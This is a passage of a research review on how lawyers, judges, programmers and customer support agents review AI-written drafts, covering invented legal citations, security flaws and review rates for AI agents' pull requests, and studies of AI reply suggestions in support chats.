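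In University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Nicholas Bednar ’16, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen, and Daniel Schwarcz Co-Author* (2026), the researchers advise lawyers not to rely on AI when they are under severe time pressure or mentally tired. The advice is sensible, but the trial didn't test it because everyone had the same 20 minutes. A follow-up could give students either 20 minutes or an hour, with or without AI. It would also show whether the newer models of late 2026 still make strong memos worse. Schwarcz said that o1-preview and Vincent had helped the best students too, although those students wrote with AI from the start instead of using it to polish finished work.

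### Citations that nobody looked up

Language models sometimes invent court cases, with names, dates and quotations. A lawyer can usually catch an invented case in minutes by searching for it in a legal database. When one reaches a judge, the most likely explanation is that nobody checked. These mistakes are therefore good evidence of failed review, but they don't show much about how well lawyers judge an AI's reasoning.

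Several people can miss the same fabricated legal authority. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas describes *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, an Indian insolvency case in which a tribunal relied on six authorities, three of which did not exist. The bank confirmed that its lawyers had never cited them and that they came from the tribunal's own research. The decision survived a first appeal, but India's Supreme Court set aside the appeal tribunal's order in July 2026.

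In another Indian case, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, a trial court cited four cases that AI had made up. The Andhra Pradesh High Court noticed but declined to interfere because it considered the legal reasoning sound. The Supreme Court, however, treated reliance on fake judgments as a question of misconduct. The High Court's distinction between citations and reasoning still matters for research, because an invented citation shows that nobody checked that part of the text, but not that AI changed the decision. The trial judge may have decided first and used AI only to find support.

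Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions from around the world that deal with AI-invented material. It is useful for seeing what goes wrong, but the number of entries is not a failure rate. That number depends on at least four things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an invention × share missed in review × share a court notices and records

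The database could gain the same number of entries whether reviewers catch most invented cases or none. Suppose lawyers and litigants submit a million AI-assisted filings, 1% of the drafts contain an invented case, reviewers miss 20% of those, and courts record half of the ones that get through. The database would gain 1,000 entries. Ten million filings would also add 1,000 if 0.1% of the drafts contained an invented case, reviewers missed every one, and courts recorded a tenth of them.

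A rising count is also hard to interpret because more lawyers now use AI. Where use has doubled, as in Texas, the number of invented citations could double too, even if lawyers checked as carefully as before. Many entries in the database come from people representing themselves, who are not professional reviewers. To estimate a failure rate, researchers could take a random sample of filings, check every citation, and ask which filings began as AI drafts.

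### The theories a draft leaves out

Checking that every cited case exists does not show whether the draft overstates what a case supports or omits an unfavorable one. Some lawyers also worry that a first draft may keep a lawyer from considering other theories of a case, meaning other accounts of the facts and the law that explain why the client should win. No experiment described here has tested this claim directly.

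Suppose a client buys a machine that never produces what the seller promised. An AI memo competently analyses breach of contract and finds that the contract caps damages at the purchase price. A lawyer who started from the client's story might ask what the salesman said before the client signed, and consider a misrepresentation claim that could avoid the cap. If she starts from the memo, she may spend the afternoon improving its analysis of the cap and miss that claim. The client can then lose the claim permanently, because courts often refuse to hear a claim that the client could have brought in an earlier case.

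Lawyers seem most likely to miss an issue that an AI draft omits when they don't know the field. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI*, Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers often struggle to understand AI answers on complex or unfamiliar law well enough to evaluate them. A specialist in sales disputes would probably think of misrepresentation even if an AI memo left it out, but a junior lawyer might not know that anything was missing.

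The argument also has weaknesses. Lawyers working alone get attached to their first theory too, and a model can list alternatives much faster than a lawyer can. The Minnesota results also count slightly against the argument, because students who had started with AI did better on the application memo, which had to cover arguments, weaknesses and counterarguments. But all the students were working from the same five sources on a question the researchers had already defined.

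A commenter on Leiter Reports suggested that AI may be strong when the legal framework is fixed and weaker when the lawyer has to work out which framework suits the client. Researchers could test this by giving lawyers a client's file that supports several workable theories, randomly varying which one the AI draft pursues, and counting the theories the lawyers consider.

### Judges

Very few of the federal judges surveyed in December 2025 said they draft with AI, but judges may not know everything their staff do. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors. In letters Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, they said an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Like invented citations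 in lawyers' briefs, these rulings are examples of missing review, so they can't show how well judges review AI drafts.

The closest experiment to judges reviewing AI drafts involves default judgments, a simpler kind of decision. When someone sued over a debt never responds, the court can rule for the company that sued. The Los Angeles Superior Court receives as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, while another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

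In one study, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed cases with or without an assistant built with GPT-4.1. The assistant states whether a case meets each legal requirement and quotes the relevant passages from the file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. On one requirement, that the amount requested match the original complaint, they caught 94% of the faulty cases, compared with 61% for students without it.

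The assisted students accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements, so following it was mostly justified. Students using it were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven, which suggests they weren't just copying it, although differences this small could be due to chance.

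The quotations may have helped because quotations, like highlights, send readers to the source, while a summary can replace it. Worledge and colleagues recount that *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared AI highlights with AI summaries in an experiment with 206 law students reading legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the complaint cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

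A default judgment is also easier to check than most rulings. Each requirement has a yes-or-no answer, and the evidence is in the file. In a contested case, the judge also has to decide which facts matter and how far an earlier decision applies.

Judges have more experience with AI-style advice in the form of risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, found that the scores had at most modest effects on decisions. In the first randomized field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the scores followed the recommendation 70% of the time but made errors at a similar rate to judges who didn't see them. In Virginia, the influence of such scores declined over the years.

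These results should be weighed against the experiments in which random numbers swayed judges' sentences. They don't establish how judges would respond to draft rulings, because a risk score is only a number and the judge has to find her own reasons. A draft ruling also supplies reasons, and she would have to write new ones to reject it.

Drafts could also change how strictly judges apply the law. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model cases from earlier experiments with human judges, and the model followed the law more strictly than the judges had. If other models do the same, judges who start from their drafts may become stricter too. Some people would welcome that, while others think judges should leave room for circumstances the rules didn't foresee. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law substantially shaped by AI would be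 legitimate even if the AI's reasoning were as good as a human's.

No study seems to have directly tested how much a draft ruling influences the decision. Researchers could do this without knowing which side deserved to win. They would give judges or their clerks the same contested case and randomly assign each person a draft for the claimant, an equally good draft for the defendant, or no draft. If 65% ruled for the claimant after reading the draft for the claimant and 45% did after reading the draft for the defendant, the choice of draft would have changed the outcome in a fifth of cases.

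## How closely do programmers examine the code that AI suggests?

Programmers can check an AI draft by running it, which doctors and lawyers can't do. If the code crashes or prints the wrong total, they learn of the mistake without reading the code. This should make code one of the safer kinds of AI draft, but it also gives programmers a reason to read less, and code that runs without errors can still solve the wrong problem.

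### One keystroke or a whole change

Once a programmer accepts a code suggestion, or completion, nothing in the file distinguishes its lines from those she typed herself.

Someone reviewing an agent's pull request sees the lines the agent added and removed, often in several files, and has to work out the purpose of the change before judging it. Code-hosting sites record whether reviewers approve the change, ask for revisions or just comment, so researchers know more about how people review pull requests than about how they read completions.

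How much a completion influences a programmer probably depends on whether they already have a solution in mind. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Barke and colleagues of 20 people using Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Sometimes the programmers knew what they wanted to write and used Copilot to write it faster, so they could compare its suggestion with their own plan. At other times they were unsure how to proceed and used the suggestion as a starting point. This resembles seeing an AI draft before forming one's own judgment, and it leaves a programmer with less to check the suggestion against.

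### A choice that later edits leave in place

Suppose a programmer at an online shop types the first line of this Python function and accepts a completion for the rest:

```python
def load_prices(path):
    prices = {}
    try:
        for line in open(path):
            name, price = line.split(",")
            prices[name] = float(price)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return prices
```

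The function reads a file with one product per line and returns a dictionary, a data structure that stores each price under the product's name. It works on a tidy file, but the completion handles two cases in ways the programmer may never have considered. A dictionary holds one entry per name, so if the shop sells two products called "Blue mug", the second price silently replaces the first. The `except` and `pass` lines make the program ignore errors. If line 40 of 500 contains a typo, the function stops there and returns only the prices above it, with no warning.

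Over the next few weeks she adds discounts, converts currencies and renames variables, but she keeps the draft's data structure and its policy on errors. She could rewrite most of the original lines without changing either. The new code also makes both harder to reverse. For example, once a dozen other functions look up prices by name, switching to product codes means changing all of them.

People write code like this without AI too, and most of the evidence that AI makes it more common comes from what people report. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, and 68.6% agreed that AI solutions may harm a system's long-term architecture. Participants blamed inconsistent designs and rework partly on AI tools that lacked context about the project or made changes nobody had requested. But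 the paper also cites an experiment by Borg and colleagues in which code written with AI help was not significantly harder for later developers to maintain.

### How programmers read suggestions

*Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) cites research in which users accepted about 30% of Copilot's suggestions. This rate doesn't measure how closely they read the suggestions. A programmer who keeps typing may be counted as rejecting a suggestion she never noticed, and another may accept a suggestion before reading it closely and deleting half of it.

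Studies of time and attention seem to conflict. Burelli and colleagues cite one study in which programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying suggestions, and another in which developers scrutinised an AI's suggestions less than a human partner's. In their own experiment, brain and eye recordings showed some signs that students were less mentally engaged when using AI, but each sign appeared in only one of the two tasks. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, found that AI users focused more on evaluating and verifying code than people working without AI. However, the researchers put people who rarely used AI in the comparison group, so the groups differed from the start. The results may also be compatible, since someone who types less can spend a larger share of her time checking and still check each line less carefully.

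*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it.

Participants looked longer at passages with the AI label, by as much as 15 seconds, or 60%, for a passage of 25 lines. But their eye jumps, which tend to be shorter when people read line by line, stayed the same length. Many participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings show only that they spent longer on it. The extra time may still have helped, for instance if they reread difficult lines. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't count how many each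 person found, so we can't tell whether it did.

### Less secure, or just insecure?

Security flaws are hard to catch by inspection because insecure code usually works. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues had 47 people, mostly students, write short programs that were easy to make insecure. They randomly gave 33 of them an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI code model. That group wrote less secure code than the other 14 on four of five tasks. In a database task, 36% of the assisted group left their program open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form, compared with 7% of the unassisted group.

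The assisted group nevertheless rated their answers as more secure on every task. One participant got an insecure answer from the assistant, fixed an error that stopped it from running, wrote tests, and submitted the code when it passed them. Of the secure answers, 87% involved significant edits to the assistant's draft.

The experiment's evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. When the researchers combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). In another early Codex study, of 58 students, Sandoval and colleagues found that those with assistance produced at most 10% more critical security bugs than those without. Models also improved. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), a 2023 replication found that 27.25% of suggestions were insecure, down from 36.54%.

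*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 professional developers. Each did one task with Copilot, which ran on GPT-4o at the time, and another without AI. In the harder task, connecting a program to a user's Gmail account, 20 of the 22 developers using Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 working without it. The developers using Copilot took 23 minutes on average, compared with 62 for the others.

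None of the code was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the researchers had told everyone that they would assess security. Only two developers deliberately mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. On the Gmail task, two developers with Copilot and five without it recognised that their solution was insecure, but this difference could be due to chance.

These developers seem not to have known about several of the protections their code lacked, and Copilot didn't supply them, so the result doesn't support the idea that Copilot made them less careful. Copilot still doubled the number of working programs with security holes, and those are the ones a company might release. GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer assistants may well supply more of the missing protections.

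### Who reviews an agent's changes?

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of them. The results differ in projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. The table gives shares of all pull requests, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
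|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Only AI reviewers | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |

People took part in reviewing about the same share of AI agents' pull requests as of people's, but their comments differed. On agents' pull requests, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on people's. The remaining comments ranged from detailed criticism to "thanks", so even counting only those doesn't show how closely people examined the code.

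The trend depends on what researchers count. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined AI agents' changes that developers had merged into public projects. The share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the level for people's changes, about 14%, by early 2026. However, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the task. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. She knows best what the code should do, but she is also the least likely to question whether the task made sense.

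A few very busy contributors can also skew an average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

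### Do reviewers get used to agents?

A person who reviews a lot of agents' code may start to trust it more. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest tenth of reviews to their latest. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

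The researchers think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers often comment on a line because they object to it, so if the agents' code improved, someone reading as carefully as before would also approve more and comment less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, again linked the rise in approvals to a reviewer's experience rather than the date, which is some evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation. Reviewers may also learn what an agent does well and reasonably trust it more. To distinguish warranted reliance from automation bias, researchers would have to plant errors in some pull requests and count how many of them experienced reviewers catch.

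Agarwal and colleagues think these results conflict with their own, but both sets of results could be right. People may be reviewing more of the agents' changes while each review becomes less thorough.

The number of comments reviewers leave doesn't establish how closely they read AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than people's did, while Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' code. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no recorded review comments on most agents' pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. Reviewers may write more because they are reading more closely or because the code is worse, and someone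 who approves without comment may have read every line.

### When a company doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on the volume of code to review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

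The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Approvals without comment stayed at about 50% of pull requests. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled, and many more changes went through with no human review. If the share of pull requests with no human reviewer rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, the number without a human reviewer grew about ninefold.

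Reviewers checked AI-written code no more lightly than other code. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as those without it. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The thinning of review therefore seems to come from the volume of code rather than from special trust in AI. These findings come from one company with unlimited AI budgets, and others may cope differently. In vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects that run language models, Li and colleagues found that comments per merged pull request rose about fourfold as monthly volume rose about twentyfold. They estimate that bots wrote only 15–20% of the extra comments.

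### What reverts miss

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change. They reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence that reviewers were still catching important faults.

To revert a change, programmers have to notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is easier than patching it. The missing prices in the shop example could go unnoticed for months. By then other code would depend on the function, so a programmer would probably patch the function rather than revert the change. Security holes may cause no visible trouble until someone exploits them, and programmers rarely revert code that is merely hard to maintain.

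Less careful review could keep the revert rate down, because people find fewer faults in code they don't read. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and colleagues notice ten of them and revert five, a revert rate of 0.5%. If 40 changes are faulty but colleagues still notice only ten and revert five, the revert rate stays the same.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix soon after merging an AI-written change. They weren't, but the researchers could tell only that a fix was in the same repository, not whether it repaired the same code. Tracing failures in deployed software back to the changes that caused them would be a better measure.

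### What tests can and can't check

A compiler translates code into a form the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Neither check depends on how tired the reviewer is or how polished the code looks, and a doctor reviewing a reply to a patient has no comparable check.

But a test covers only a case that someone thought of. The price function would pass a test with three error-free lines. To test how it handles a line with a typo, the programmer first has to decide whether the program should stop, skip the line or warn someone, and the suggested code already does one of these before she has decided.

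An agent that writes both the code and the tests can repeat the same misunderstanding in both. Suppose a shop asks for "10% off orders over £100". The agent applies the discount only to the amount above £100, so a £120 order costs £118, and it writes a test that expects £118. The test passes, although the shop meant to charge £108. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, seven reviewers used the prompt as a requirement to check the code against. This can reveal that the AI departed from its instructions, but it may miss a misunderstanding like this one because the wording of the request fits both calculations.

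Some reviewers also read less because they have tests. One engineer in that study would glance at AI code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise rely on the tests. Another developer thought this was risky because AI code might pass the tests and "still be logically wrong". In Jahan and colleagues' survey, 89.8% of developers said they regularly verify AI code, and more of them did so by reading it than by running automated tests. Their answers don't show how thoroughly they read it.

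### When another AI does the reading

AI systems now do much of the code review as well. The company that He and colleagues studied eventually let some changes through with only an AI review and automatic approval. It kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful human review, which did not get faster. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review still took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

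An AI reviewer can catch mistakes that the developer missed. Mousavi and colleagues went back to 38 of their participants' chats and asked Copilot to review the code for security. It corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code could use an outdated encryption standard, so asking for a review would have helped many of these developers. But it corrected only 42% of the cases in which the program didn't check that it had reached the right server. On the Gmail task, it did not mention three protections that every program lacked.

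The developers, the AI that helped write the code and the AI that reviewed it had all missed those three gaps. A second check is less useful when it tends to miss the same things as the first, which is likely when a model reviews its own work. A newer or different model might have caught all three gaps, but it would still have trouble with the shop's discount, because nobody had written down which version the shop wanted.

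## What do suggested replies do to customer support agents?

A support chat usually ends within an hour, and companies often record whether it solved the problem and how satisfied the customer was. Researchers can therefore study the effects of AI drafts across millions of conversations, a scale nobody has reached with legal memos or visit notes. But they rarely have an expert's opinion of each reply, so most of the evidence concerns speed, ratings and repeat contacts.

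### The first large study

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support to small American businesses by chat. Most worked in the Philippines. A chat took about 40 minutes, and the agent spent much of that time working out what was wrong. The AI tool, built on GPT-3, suggested replies and links to technical documents in real time. Its makers trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents.

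The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents first needed a three-hour training session, and because only two people ran the sessions and money was limited, members of the same team got access in different months. The researchers compared the change in each agent's work after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it. This removes the effects of lasting differences between agents and of events, such as tax season, that affect everyone. It is weaker than random assignment because managers chose who went first. A small randomized pilot gave similar results, but the researchers didn't know who had been in its control group, so they compared the pilot agents who got the tool with all the agents who didn't have it.

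With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, up from two to about 2.3. (The 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 14% gain.) Agents finished chats sooner and handled more of them at once. The share of problems they resolved rose 1.3 percentage points from 82%, an increase that was not statistically significant, and customer satisfaction barely changed.

The gains went mainly to weaker and newer agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they had the tool. With it, the lowest fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, and the quality of their chats improved too. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The top fifth became no more productive overall, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly.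 AI also narrowed the gap between strong and weak law students.

Quality may have fallen among the most skilled agents because they sent adequate suggestions when they could have written something better. The decline may also reflect regression to the mean, which may have affected the law students' revisions too. The researchers checked for regression to the mean in problems resolved per hour, which kept rising among strong and weak agents alike, but they did not check for it in the two quality measures that fell.

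### Writing like the best agents

To find out whether the tool changed how agents wrote, the researchers turned the text of their chats into embeddings, or lists of numbers. They then calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of texts:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / 25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries. A score of 1 means the two texts are as similar as the method can measure, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

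Chats by high-skilled and low-skilled agents had an average similarity of 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. An agent's own chats from different months scored 0.67, so the tool brought the two groups about halfway to that level. Low-skilled agents changed their writing more than high-skilled ones did, which suggests that the groups converged mainly because low-skilled agents began to write more like high-skilled ones.

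The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because the topics of the chats may also have changed. Stock phrases could explain some of the convergence too. The tool had learned that lines such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" went with good outcomes, and two agents who both send that line will look more alike even if only one of them can find the fault. Still, the weaker agents did solve more problems, so the convergence came with better service. The oncologists in Boston agreed more when they edited drafts, but nobody knows whether their advice improved.

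The harm may come later, because the tool learns from the best agents. Suppose a software update stops customers from printing payroll reports. A few skilled agents work out a fix, their chats become training data, and the tool soon suggests the fix to everyone. If those agents get used to sending the tool's existing advice, the fix may take longer to appear. Top agents in the study did follow more suggestions over time, at the same pace as everyone else, even though the quality of their chats had slipped.

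Two findings make this less worrying in the short run. The tool made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic, so agents still had to solve new problems themselves. Agents who joined later, and so got a more recent version, also gained about as much in their first month as the early users had. The study was too short to rule out a slower decline. One manager told the researchers that some contact centres already have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. That seems a sensible use of their time, but bonuses for handling more chats per hour give agents little reason to do it unasked.

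### When the tool went down

An agent who works faster with suggestions may have learned from them or may just be copying them. If she is only copying, she should return to her original speed when the suggestions stop, or become slower than that if she has also lost skill.

The tool sometimes failed for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. Normally 60–70% of chats got suggestions, but that morning almost none did. The researchers used the supplier's records to identify the largest failures, then compared the length of chats during those failures with the length of chats from before the agents had the tool. They used length because they couldn't tell which individual chats had ended in a solution.

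When the tool was down, agents still finished chats roughly 15–25% faster than before they had it. The gain depended on how long they had used the tool and whether they had followed its suggestions. Agents who had used it for one month before an outage were not much faster than before, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. Agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month sped up quickly, even during outages. Those who had mostly ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages than before they got the tool, however long they had had access.

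Copying can't explain this, since there was nothing to copy, whereas learning would produce an advantage that grows with exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. For instance, an agent who never tries recapping the problem won't discover that customers like it.

Taken literally, the estimates mean that agents were faster during outages than when the tool was working, when chats were only 10–15% shorter than before. More likely, the outage estimates are imprecise or the chats during outages were easier. Outages also didn't affect agents at random, because some affected only people who logged in after the crash. Agents who follow advice closely may be quick learners with or without AI.

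Even if the result is right, it measures only speed, over a few hours at a time. It doesn't show whether agents would keep the skill through months without the tool, or whether their faster answers were as good. Because it compares agents with their own earlier work, it is evidence against deskilling but provides little evidence about people who had the tool from their first day. Support agents may also be unusually well placed to learn from suggestions, because they handle many similar problems and see the customer's response within minutes.

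Another possibility is that the agents who remained after three months were the better learners. Bloom and Moore (2026) have registered a trial, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, to test whether gains come from workers improving or from less productive workers leaving. A large technology company randomly gave some of its sales and support staff AI tools that listen to calls and suggest what to say. The trial is due to end in December 2026.

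### A randomized trial at Alibaba

The largest experiment to vary whether agents see a draft took place in January and February 2024 at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company gave 2,895 randomly chosen agents an assistant for four weeks, while another 3,045 worked without it. All had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and agents could send the text with one click, copy and edit it, or write their own.

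The results differ from those of the first study:

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical chat | About 40 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| Speed | 15% more problems resolved per hour | Chats 1.1% shorter |
| Customer satisfaction | No clear change | Up 0.04 points on a five-point scale |
| Problems solved | No clear change in resolution rate | No clear change in repeat contacts |
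| Strongest agents | Slightly lower quality | Lower ratings, more repeat contacts |

The Alibaba figures average over all agents who had the assistant, including the many who rarely used it. The estimated effects of using it are about four times as large, but still modest. After 38% of chats, customers came back with the same problem within three days, and the assistant didn't change that rate. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules fix what agents may offer. An agent with a better-worded reply still can't give a refund that the rules forbid.

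Agents' use of the assistant also led customers to write shorter messages, send fewer pictures and answer more often with a brief "yes". The AI may simply have identified the problem and saved them the trouble of explaining it. But a customer who gets a plausible diagnosis straight away may also agree to it without mentioning a second fault. The draft would then have shaped how both the agent and the customer saw the problem.

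The researchers divided agents into fifths by their earlier ratings and estimated that access to the assistant raised the lowest group's ratings by 0.81 points and lowered the highest group's by 0.28. Top agents who used it spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly later in the conversation, which the researchers suggest is why their customers were less happy. These estimates look too large because the AI would have to account for the lowest group's entire rise, from 2.18 to 2.98. Some of the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top may instead be regression to the mean, though the first study also found small declines among top agents.

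### Sending suggestions unedited

Agents don't accept most suggestions. In the first study, they followed 38% on average. At Alibaba, they used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats, and 17.9% of agents never used one. When agents did use one, they usually sent it unedited (17.1% of chats) rather than editing it first (4.4%). Only the unedited share grew over the four weeks.

As with doctors' replies to patients, this could mean that agents use only the good suggestions. Ni and colleagues tested this by comparing the problem the AI diagnosed with the category the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The highest-rated agents used the assistant in 19.7% of chats where the two matched and in 15.5% where they didn't. For the lowest-rated agents, the figures were 40.4% and 37.0%.

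The researchers take these gaps as a sign that agents were selective, but the agents were only slightly so, since they used suggestions with an apparently wrong diagnosis almost as often as the others. The measure is imperfect, because a suggestion can be useful even if its category is wrong, and a misled agent may record the AI's mistaken category, which would count as a match.

### Where suggestions help less

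A year-long field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, with 138 agents and over 250,000 conversations, again found that newer agents gained most. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, suggestions made replies 22% faster on average and an estimated 70% faster for a brand-new agent. They also made agents' messages more empathetic and informative. But customers with repeat complaints were hardly any happier, because no reply could fix underlying problems such as recurring late deliveries. Very fast replies also made customers who had just been transferred from a chatbot suspect that they were still talking to one.

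In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas studied agents at a meal delivery company. They found that AI improved the mood of agents who worked only in chat but worsened the mood of those who also worked in channels without AI, apparently because that work now felt harder by comparison.

Weaker workers do not always benefit most. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a sales experiment with 40 agents and 3,144 customers. When working with a chatbot, lower-skilled agents reported stress and lower morale, while higher-skilled agents felt freer and more motivated. The review suggests that AI supports weaker workers when it guides them during the conversation, as the tool in the first study did.

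### The cases that still reach people

Companies increasingly let AI reply without an agent, which changes the work left for agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports on five automated systems in live use. Four scored within about ten points of expert human agents on customer satisfaction. The fifth, which helps people with overdue loans, scored 23.6 points lower than the experts. If companies automate where AI does nearly as well as people, agents will handle more of the conversations about debt and fewer about routine matters. The average gains from 2020 and 2024 may then be a poor guide to future gains, because agents achieved them on a mix of easy and hard cases.

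Agents may also take over chats in which an AI has already frustrated the customer. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI that answered some customers itself, and 345 others to handle all their chats unaided. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that ratings for chats simple enough for the AI fell by 0.41 points out of five, although repeat contacts didn't rise. When a worker took over because the AI couldn't solve a problem, customers were about as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout. When the software called in a worker because the customer was getting frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in similar chats handled by people, and the worker wrote less and offered fewer solutions.

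That last comparison probably exaggerates the harm, since the researchers could match chats by topic and customer but not by how angry the customer would become. The harm was smaller when workers stepped in on their own initiative, which they usually did earlier. The same workers also got slightly better ratings on the chats they handled entirely by themselves, which they could now give more attention.

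Support agents can speed up automation by approving suggestions. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system that first suggested steps to agents, then learned from records of their actions to complete some cases alone. Agents accepted 85–92% of its suggestions to click a button, close a chat or transfer a customer. Many of these steps were presumably obvious, but an agent who accepts a wrong suggestion out of habit may teach the system to repeat the mistake in cases it handles alone.

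## Do professionals lose skill when AI writes the first draft?

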